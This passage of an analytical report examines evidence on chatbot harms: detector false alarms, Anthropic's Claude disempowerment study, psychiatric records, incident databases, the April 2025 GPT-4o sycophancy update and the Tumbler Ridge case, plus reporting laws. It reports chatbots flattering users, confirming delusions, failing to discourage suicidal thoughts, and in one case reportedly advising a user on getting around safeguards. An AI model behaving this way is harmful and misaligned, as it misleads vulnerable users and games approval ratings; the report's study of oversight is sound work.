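The false-alarm rate is the share of unaffected users whom the detector flags, or one minus the specificity. Suppose 0.07 percent is simply the share of users flagged, and the sensitivity is 95 percent. If the detector wrongly flags one unaffected user in 10,000, the true share is 0.063 percent. At five in 10,000 it is 0.021 percent, and at seven in 10,000 every flag could be false. The flagged share can also be lower than the true share. If the detector wrongly flags one unaffected user in 10,000 but catches only half of the affected users, the true share is 0.12 percent.

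A change in the false-alarm rate can also create a false trend. If an adjustment to the detection software raised the rate from one to two in 10,000, ChatGPT would seem to have 80,000 more users in distress each week. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

Whether a detector is good enough when only 6 percent of its alarms are correct depends on what an alarm triggers. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but sending the police to that person's home could do a lot. If a second detector with the same accuracy checked only the flagged users, it would flag 632 of the affected people and 100 others, so 86 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct. That assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but both might wrongly flag a user who is writing a novel about a man with delusions.

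### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude might weaken its users' own judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- Claude could distort someone's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
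- Someone could leave moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Someone could hand over personal decisions, such as what to write to that partner.

The researchers measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what people value or what they did afterwards. The most common type of severe potential was for distorting reality, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. The overall rate could therefore fall just because more programmers started using Claude.

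Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048 percent of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In another 0.018 percent, users had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it had drafted, and showed signs, often by expressing regret, that this went against their values. The researchers think these figures are probably a lower bound, because people seldom return to a conversation to report what went wrong.

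That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the software may also have misclassified some conversations. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale from none to severe. A conversation that the software rated severe and a person rated moderate would count as a match, so the check is little help in judging how accurate the severe ratings are. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

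The software also rated each conversation separately. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A detector that assesses one conversation at a time could rate each of these users' conversations as only mildly worrying.

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released two new models. But the rise took months, and a change caused only by the new models should have appeared almost at once. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards more personal conversations can't fully explain the trend.

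The rise may partly reflect which conversations people chose to rate. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If better models cut those complaints to 200, the worrying share rises from 1 percent to 1.4 percent, even though the number of worrying conversations hasn't changed.

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o is one suspected cause of the Human Line Project's cluster of cases in mid-2025, but it can't directly explain a rise among Claude users at about the same time. A shared factor, such as people becoming more willing to confide in chatbots, might have contributed to both increases, or the timing may be a coincidence.

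Users' ratings were a poor warning of distorted beliefs. Conversations with moderate or severe potential, and those in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users gave lower ratings when they had acted in ways they regretted. A company that relied on complaints might therefore learn about a user who regretted messaging an ex-partner, but miss one who was grateful to Claude for confirming a conspiracy theory.

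### Psychiatric records from Tennessee and Denmark

Company logs seldom show whether a user was already ill or later needed treatment. Psychiatric records can, but their information about chatbot use usually comes only from the patient. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched their records after noticing more patients with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

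*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers looked for AI-related words, kept only patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, and read the remaining notes. They found 73 patients. For 28 of them, or 0.013 percent of everyone who received care, the notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for something unrelated, such as finding recipes.

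Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29 percent of those who only had delusions about AI and 18 percent of those with unrelated use. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases (64 percent) and had become the subject of the delusion in six. It seemed to have started psychosis in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

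Many patients were in a first episode, yet the chatbot rarely appeared to have started one. Both can be true because 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, so most already had some kind of mental health problem, and because psychosis tends to develop gradually. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in its early stages are "hungry for answers" about what they are experiencing. If so, the illness may lead them to the chatbot, which then makes the illness worse.

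The questions doctors ask could also have raised the first-episode share. Doctors usually ask patients with new psychosis about recent changes in their lives, and may ask fewer such questions of someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note the model's documented sycophancy but say their study can't establish a cause. Growth in ChatGPT use alone could explain the timing. Mengesha and colleagues list about 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. If the number rose steadily from zero at ChatGPT's launch to each figure in turn, then stayed level until April 2026, almost 90 percent of ChatGPT use during the study came after GPT-4o's release. At a constant risk per user, about 25 of the 28 cases would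 also have come after the release. The records also name ChatGPT in only 15 cases.

The true number of cases at Vanderbilt could be much higher than 28, because a patient is counted only if someone mentioned the chatbot and a doctor wrote it down. If that happened for one affected patient in ten, the real number would be 280. Even patients who admit to using a chatbot may not reveal what they discussed with it, which *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, describes as missing clinical evidence. But 28 could also be an overcount, since some of those patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

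Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University did a similar search of the psychiatric records of about 54,000 patients in Denmark. They found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, from 126 patients. The notes for 38 of those patients were compatible with harm, including 11 whose delusions had worsened, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Some other patients may have benefited from using chatbots, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes describing possible harm became more common over time, which growing use and attention could explain.

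The 38 patients are 30 percent of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot, which is not the same as the rate of harm among all patients who use chatbots. Doctors in the Danish system do not routinely ask about chatbots, so they probably record trouble more often than ordinary use. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that in surveys from Germany, Britain and the United States, roughly 25 to 50 percent of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. If a quarter of the Danish patients had done the same, about 13,500 of them would have used chatbots this way, more than 100 times the number whose notes mention one.

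Clinicians' impressions differ. John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of patients with "AI psychosis" after reading news reports. But he told the Harvard Gazette for *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that the situation in clinics and emergency departments looked very different from those reports. A Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had grown after long conversations with AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. A Michigan psychiatrist had not treated any patient whose psychosis a chatbot had triggered, but had started asking about chatbots, according to the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis*.

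These accounts are compatible. Twenty-eight cases in 40 months is less than one a month for an entire medical centre, so many psychiatrists would see none. If chatbots had doubled the number of people with psychosis, busy emergency departments would probably have noticed, so the lack of a wave is reasonable evidence against an increase that large. It is only weak evidence against an increase of a few percent.

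### How a study became an incident

In February 2026 the Danish study was added to the OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses AI to find and classify news reports about harm from AI. The entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), justifies the classification by stating that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions". But the researchers had emphasised that they did not show a direct causal link, according to a university statement republished by Neuroscience News. The entry counts as one incident, although the study describes 38 patients with possible harm.

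The OECD monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could have led to harm) when Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026. The AI Incident Database, where volunteers submit reports and human editors check them, listed 1,460 incidents. The difference is largely due to method. The OECD's software processes news in four-day windows, so it may record the same event again when newspapers return to it weeks later.

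A harm reaches either database only if someone notices it, recognises AI's part in it, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it as an incident. Small differences at each step multiply. If a dramatic failure has an 80 percent chance of passing each of the six steps, it has a 26 percent chance of being listed. A slow or private harm with a 50 percent chance at each step has a 1.6 percent chance. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to favour sudden, unusual events that affect English speakers who can make themselves heard. Their example of the opposite is a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

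The databases' figures on chatbots and self-harm vary widely depending on how one counts. Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching OECD entries for the United States in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of suicidal users and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

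### Estimating harmful replies about suicide

Since the databases contained so few individual cases, Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful replies from other data. They asked how often, when US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. The calculation had three steps:

1. They estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week. They took ChatGPT's published user numbers, assumed that 18 percent of users were American, and scaled the result up for other chatbots according to web traffic. The number grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
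2. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent to every week and every company. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They multiplied the conversations by the share in which the chatbot responded badly. They assumed 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

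The number of harmful responses grew 1.7-fold while conversations tripled, so the failure rate fell from 60 percent to 33 percent. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. Allowing for errors in their estimates, they gave this conclusion a weight of 59 percent, a rising rate 10 percent, and no classification 32 percent.

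On the same assumptions, the estimated annual total of harmful chatbot responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but this increase obscures a sharp fall in the second half of 2025. The weekly number rose from about 31,000 in January 2024 to a peak of roughly 150,000 in July 2025, just before the assumed failure rate dropped. By December 2025 it was down to about 29,000, although chatbots had seven times as many users as in January 2024.

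The failure rates are the weakest part of the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues took them from OpenAI's tests of "challenging" conversations, which OpenAI chose because its models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI states that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use, so the real number of harmful responses was probably well below 4 million. If the models failed a tenth as often in ordinary conversations, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

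The trend is more reliable than the totals, because it would not change if the tests overstated the failure rate by the same factor in both years. OpenAI's other results are a partial check on the tests. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, failures in conversations about suicide fell by 65 percent in ordinary use and by 61 percent on the hard tests, so the tests seem to have measured that improvement fairly well.

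The earlier improvement, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, is less certain. The assumed rates imply that failures fell by 87 percent between GPT-4o and the October version of GPT-5, but clinicians who judged hard conversations found a fall of 52 percent. If the failure rate fell only from 60 to 29 percent in August 2025 and stayed there, the total for 2025 would be about 5 million and the average rate about 43 percent.

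This conclusion depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues did not observe any conversations, and they assumed that other companies' chatbots failed as often as ChatGPT and improved at the same time. Character.AI and similar services could have failed at different rates or improved at different times, and many of the best-known deaths involve teenagers, an important part of those services' audience. The estimate also counts responses rather than injuries. The United States has about 49,000 suicides a year, so even if the 4 million figure were right, very few of those responses could have been followed by a death.

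### Harms with too little data to classify

Mengesha and colleagues had better data on self-driving cars, because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven grew from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. Mengesha and colleagues gave this fall a weight of 91 percent, mainly because the crash count was official.

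They could not classify three other harms:

- **AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms.** Recorded breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in which investigators contributed data.
- **Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors.** The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024. These include only cases that reached a court or the press, and nobody publishes a national count of police searches.
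- **Investment scams that use deepfakes.** Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. But the FBI had not reported AI use separately before, and older surveys suggest that only about 5 percent of fraud victims complain to an official body or a consumer organisation.

Mengesha and colleagues declined to present the numbers in any of the three cases as a trend because they could not tell whether harm was growing faster than exposure. This is useful because it shows what data are missing, but it is not evidence that these harms are small or stable.

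### Similar percentages, different measurements

Several of the estimates for chatbots and mental health are remarkably close, which makes it tempting to treat them as confirming one another:

| What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users in one week | 0.07% |
| Conversations in which Claude could severely distort someone's beliefs | 1.5 million conversations in one week | 0.076% |
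| Danish patients whose notes suggest possible harm from a chatbot | About 54,000 psychiatric patients | 0.07% |
| Vanderbilt patients whose notes describe psychosis made worse by a chatbot | 215,712 mental health patients over 40 months | 0.013% |

The resemblance is a coincidence. OpenAI counted people, while Anthropic counted conversations. If each ChatGPT user had ten conversations a week, and those with signs of psychosis or mania showed them in only one, 0.07 percent of users would correspond to 0.007 percent of conversations. OpenAI also looked for signs of illness in the user, while Anthropic looked at what the chatbot and user did together, so its count could include a healthy person whom Claude misled about a medical treatment.

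Bergson and colleagues write that their Vanderbilt figure of 0.013 percent "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07 percent, but the two are not comparable. OpenAI's figure includes anyone with possible signs, whatever the cause, while the Vanderbilt figure counts only patients with both a diagnosis and a doctor's note about a harmful conversation. OpenAI's figure also covers a single week, while Vanderbilt's 28 cases are spread over about 176 weeks, or one new case every six weeks. Even if each episode lasted ten weeks, the share of patients affected in a typical week would be roughly a hundredth of OpenAI's figure.

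The calculated share also depends on which patients are included. Bergson and colleagues divided the number of cases by everyone who received mental health care, but only people with psychosis could be counted as cases. If 5 percent of the patients had psychosis, the share affected in that group would be 0.26 percent, 20 times the published share.

Both the logs and the clinical records suggest that chatbots may do harm mainly by reinforcing beliefs or symptoms that users already have. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude distorted beliefs mostly by validating what users already thought, and seldom by inventing something. At Vanderbilt, the chatbot usually amplified existing symptoms. Østergaard also thinks that chatbots help to consolidate delusions. This agreement across methods, countries and products is stronger evidence than any of the percentages. However, the Vanderbilt raters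 had to choose from preset categories and relied on doctors' second-hand descriptions of the conversations.

The records differ on whether the problem is growing, mainly because some count cases and others measure rates. Incident reports and hospital notes became more common as chatbots spread. Yet OpenAI reported fewer failures per conversation in late 2025, and in conversations that Claude users rated, signs of actual harm rose in summer 2025 and then declined. The number of people harmed could have grown while each conversation became safer. But the companies measured these declines themselves, and no clinical record yet confirms them.

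Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. This could show whether a patient's delusions appeared before or after the chatbot began to agree with them. To learn whether such conversations make psychosis more common, the researchers would also need logs from similar people who stayed well.

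## Warnings AI companies saw, compared with the foam strikes

Companies that hold chat logs sometimes see a warning before any doctor or court does. OpenAI had two such warnings in 2025. In April, some of its testers had doubts about a new version of GPT-4o, but the company released it. In June, its staff debated messages about gun violence from a user who later killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. The company banned the user but did not tell the police. Both decisions resemble NASA's handling of the foam strikes in some ways, but the differences are at least as important.

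### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two post-mortems, on April 29 and May 2, 2025. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company thinks the fault arose. After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it answer many prompts, scores the answers with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and newer data.

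Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The post-mortem describes no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

Before a release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, had experienced staff talk to it, tested its safety, and gave it to a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on emotional reliance.

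The update generally did well on the fixed tests, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some staff who talked to it were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

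OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't mention how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to judge whether OpenAI should have acted on their doubts about this one. If they had similar doubts about most updates, those doubts were a weak warning. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the measurements look good. Letting impressions block launches will probably delay some harmless updates, but that may be worth it.

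### Why users' approval was a poor test

Most faults, such as wrong answers or broken links, annoy users and give them a reason to complain. But users who are told that their plan is brilliant may reward the model for it, as participants did in the experiments on sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them, so that the models' answers look better without improving.

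The trial was also a poor check on the training because both used thumbs ratings. A model trained to get more thumbs-ups should get more in a trial, even if its advice hasn't improved. Adding users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown whether the advice deserved it.

Even if the people most at risk had objected, their ratings would barely have changed the average. Suppose 72 percent of ratings are positive, and one rating in a thousand comes from someone whom flattery could seriously harm. If all of those people gave a thumbs down, the positive share would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. A small rise in everyone else's satisfaction would more than offset that.

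Short tests can also miss harms that appear later. OpenAI wrote in its shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, someone may enjoy a chatbot's encouragement at first, then regret days later that they left their job because of it.

User feedback did help OpenAI recognise the fault after the launch, probably because some people described what was wrong in words, while the trial mainly collected ratings, preferences and usage patterns. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users by then, so even if a very small share of them found the flattery disturbing, they could produce many complaints.

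### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

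OpenAI's software had flagged her account eight months earlier. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged leaders to contact Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

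OpenAI's rule was to report a user only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that human reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy. It told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause.

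Who decided not to tell the police is still in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints from people who were at the school. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. They attribute the decision to the team's leader, Chris Lehane, or someone under him, and claim that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it. The complaint that Bond quotes makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it at first hand.

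Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false". He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that public relations played any part. In his statement, he did not say who made the final decision.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

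In her letter of February 26, O'Leary described several changes. Mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases, and the company may report a user even if they have not mentioned a target, a method and a time. Under these criteria, OpenAI would report the June account if it found it today. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026).

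O'Leary's letter said that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the new criteria "several months ago", so at least some of the work probably came before the shooting. If the company had reviewed earlier bans then, it might have reconsidered this account while the attacker was still alive. NASA similarly searched its old images for missed foam losses only after Columbia's crew had died.

Nobody knows whether a call in June would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. If they had known about the messages, they might have kept the guns away for longer, or they might have made another visit that changed nothing.

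### Comparison with the foam strike on Columbia

The same questions can be asked of all three cases:

| | Foam strike on Columbia | GPT-4o update | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did people observe? | A large piece of foam hitting the left wing, on film | A new tone, and behaviour that felt slightly off | Several days of messages about gun violence |
| How did they classify it? | A repair job for after the landing | A subjective concern, outweighed by good results | A breach of the rules, but below the threshold for telling police |
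| What further check was available? | Military images or a spacewalk | A test for sycophancy or a longer trial | Asking police to combine the messages with what they already knew |
| Who could order it? | The Shuttle's mission managers | The people at OpenAI who approved the launch | OpenAI's leaders, though the two sides dispute which ones |
| How long was there to act? | 16 days, and less for a rescue | As long as OpenAI was willing to delay | About eight months |
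| Did past survival count as proof of safety? | Yes, because earlier flights had landed safely | OpenAI cites trial users' approval instead | OpenAI's explanations do not mention it |

In all three cases, the people in charge judged a warning by a standard that could not reveal the danger. NASA's managers relied on earlier landings, but could not learn from them what this piece of foam had done to this wing. OpenAI judged its update by a measure of approval that flattery tends to raise. It judged Van Rootselaar's messages by whether they revealed a credible and imminent plan, although people who intend violence may never type one into a chatbot. The company has since relaxed that requirement, in effect accepting this criticism.

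OpenAI's staff may have applied the threshold correctly. In June the attack was still eight months away, so it was not imminent in the ordinary sense, and Van Rootselaar may not yet have decided on it. A rule that covers only imminent danger will miss people who become dangerous later, even if reviewers follow it carefully.

The burden of proof was also similar. Columbia's engineers had to show a "mandatory need" for images before they could get them, though they might have needed the images to show it. At OpenAI, the testers had only an impression to set against favourable numbers. The employees who wanted to call the police had to show that a threat was imminent, though the police were better able to find out whether it was.

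But putting that burden on the employees is much easier to defend than putting it on NASA's engineers. Photographing Columbia would have taken some time away from experiments and harmed nobody. A police visit can frighten or endanger someone who was writing a story or describing an angry fantasy, and people who fear such visits may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help. In setting its threshold, OpenAI was partly deciding how many innocent people to expose to that risk.

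NASA's record of safe landings was important in the foam-strike case, but OpenAI has no clear counterpart for the users it bans. It usually doesn't learn what they do next, so its staff could not have counted the harmless outcomes even if they had wanted to rely on them.

The GPT-4o case looks more like normalization of deviance after the withdrawal. OpenAI went back to an earlier version that it called more balanced, but its staff had been worrying about sycophancy in GPT-4o before April. The withdrawal reversed a sudden increase and left whatever sycophancy had been there before. NASA's changes to the foam in the late 1990s had a similar result, but NASA then accepted the remaining problem, whereas OpenAI said it was working on further fixes.

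### One wing and hundreds of millions of users

NASA had to assess one wing on one vehicle. A sharp enough picture could have shown the hole, and anyone who saw it would have understood what it meant. OpenAI has to decide which of its hundreds of millions of users might be dangerous, and many users discuss violence because they are writing fiction, studying history or upset by the news.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company now sorts these conversations. Software flags an account, trained reviewers read the messages in context, and a small share of cases gets a deeper investigation using structured criteria. The company notes that some risks become clear only across several conversations. It doesn't give the number of accounts it flags or reports to the police, so outsiders can't judge how unusual Van Rootselaar's messages were.

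That number matters because, as with the detectors for psychosis, most alarms about something rare will be false. Reporting every account that looked like hers would be an easy decision if there were ten a year, but 50,000 reports a year would overwhelm police forces, which would probably start to ignore them.

A photograph could have shown whether Columbia's wing was damaged, because the damage was already there. No inspection could have shown as conclusively whether she would attack, because a person's intentions can change after a visit. Police had been to her home more than once and still did not foresee the attack. Her June messages also look more alarming in hindsight. To judge the reviewers fairly, someone would have to mix her messages with those of similar users who never hurt anyone, and ask other experts to pick out the dangerous ones.

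A faulty model is much easier to inspect than a dangerous user. OpenAI could have tested the April update with a few hundred questions about bad plans and false beliefs, and counted how often it agreed. It could have repeated the test on every new version. This would have needed few resources compared with photographing an orbiter in space, so the lack of such a test is harder to excuse than the decision about the police.

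### Are chatbots easier to observe than the Shuttle?

In some respects AI companies are much better placed than NASA was. Columbia's engineers had to work from blurred film, while OpenAI's reviewers could read Van Rootselaar's exact words. A company can also rerun an old model or compare two versions in a randomised trial.

Having many users also helps AI companies detect faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 113 flights, but it should occur about 100 times in a million conversations. When OpenAI recognised the fault in GPT-4o, it changed the instructions within hours and replaced the model in about a day. NASA could not call back an orbiter after launch, and NASA took more than 20 years of foam strikes to learn how dangerous they were.

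This argument is right about what a model does, at least when it runs on the company's own servers, but much weaker on what happens to people. OpenAI could tell from its logs that GPT-4o had urged someone to act on impulse, but not whether that person then quit a job, stopped taking medication or ignored the advice. Neither post-mortem estimates how many people the update harmed. Withdrawing the update quickly limited any further harm but did not help measure the harm it had already done.

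OpenAI has an excellent record of conversations but almost no record of their outcomes. NASA, by contrast, knew how every flight had ended, although it often had a poor view of the foam coming off and misread the record of outcomes.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had the messages, while the police knew about the mental health visits and the guns. The police did not see the June messages before the attack, and OpenAI has not suggested that it knew about the visits. The ban reduced what OpenAI could see of Van Rootselaar's activity, because she carried on in an account that the company had not connected to her. It learned this only after the attack.

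More of the user's conversations with ChatGPT may soon be public. On December 3, 2026, US judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs on December 8, except those about weapons and explosives. *Mother Jones*, relying on unnamed sources, has already reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the user had made and advised her on getting around its safeguards, according to the Canadian Press. OpenAI's reviewers may not have seen these exchanges in June 2025, because the user kept using ChatGPT after the ban. The logs should help outsiders judge how ChatGPT behaved and how clear the warning was, but not what the police would have done with it.

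## What monitoring of deployed AI would need

Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI and the Canadian police each had information that the other lacked. Several laws now require AI companies to report some kinds of harm to the authorities. Most of these laws concern single events, so a slow rise in a common harm would rarely lead to a report. To notice such a rise, governments and companies would need post-deployment monitoring, the systematic collection and analysis of evidence about a system's behaviour and effects after release.

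### What companies must report

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office. This duty began in August 2025, with Commission enforcement to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

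Articles 72 and 73 require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime and to report serious incidents. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not in this category. Both articles formally took effect on August 2, 2026, but amendments in July postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices. Until then, the two articles will have little practical effect.

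A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident as soon as a causal link with its system is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

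This test works better for a single dramatic failure than for a small increase in a common illness. If an update raised psychiatric emergencies among a chatbot's users by 10 percent, only one in eleven of their emergencies would be an excess case. Even if Article 73 applied to the chatbot, the company could examine every patient without finding one whose emergency the update had probably caused.

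The main American state laws have similar limits:

| Law | Who reports to whom | What they report | Would a slow rise in a common harm trigger a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models, to the AI Office | Serious incidents | Probably not, because no single case stands out |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or the AI Office | Serious incidents with a likely causal link | No, though the provider's own monitoring might reveal it |
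| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days | No |
| California's SB 243, from July 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | How often they referred users to crisis services in the past year | The yearly number might rise, but the cause would be unclear |
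| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models, to the state | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | No |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The hypothetical 490 extra suicides a year would be almost ten times the 50-person threshold, but each would be a separate incident.

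SB 243 comes closest to counting a common harm. But companies don't have to report how many users they have, so referrals could double because there was twice as much distress, there were twice as many users or the detector became more sensitive. The increase could even be an improvement, if the chatbot had previously failed to refer people who needed help.

Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can demonstrate compliance with Article 55 by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Its safety chapter requires signatories to gather information about a model's effects after release. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving them (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Of all these rules, the code is the most likely to reveal a slow harm, because it covers large-scale manipulation and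 suggests methods such as joint research with universities. But signatories don't have to measure how often users fall ill, lose money to fraud or change their votes.

### What practitioners find missing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects complaints from people who do this work. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said they had no trusted standards for what to measure or how, and no settled way to share incidents with one another. One pointed out that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, it often can't see how the model works, and the model's developer often can't see how people use the product.

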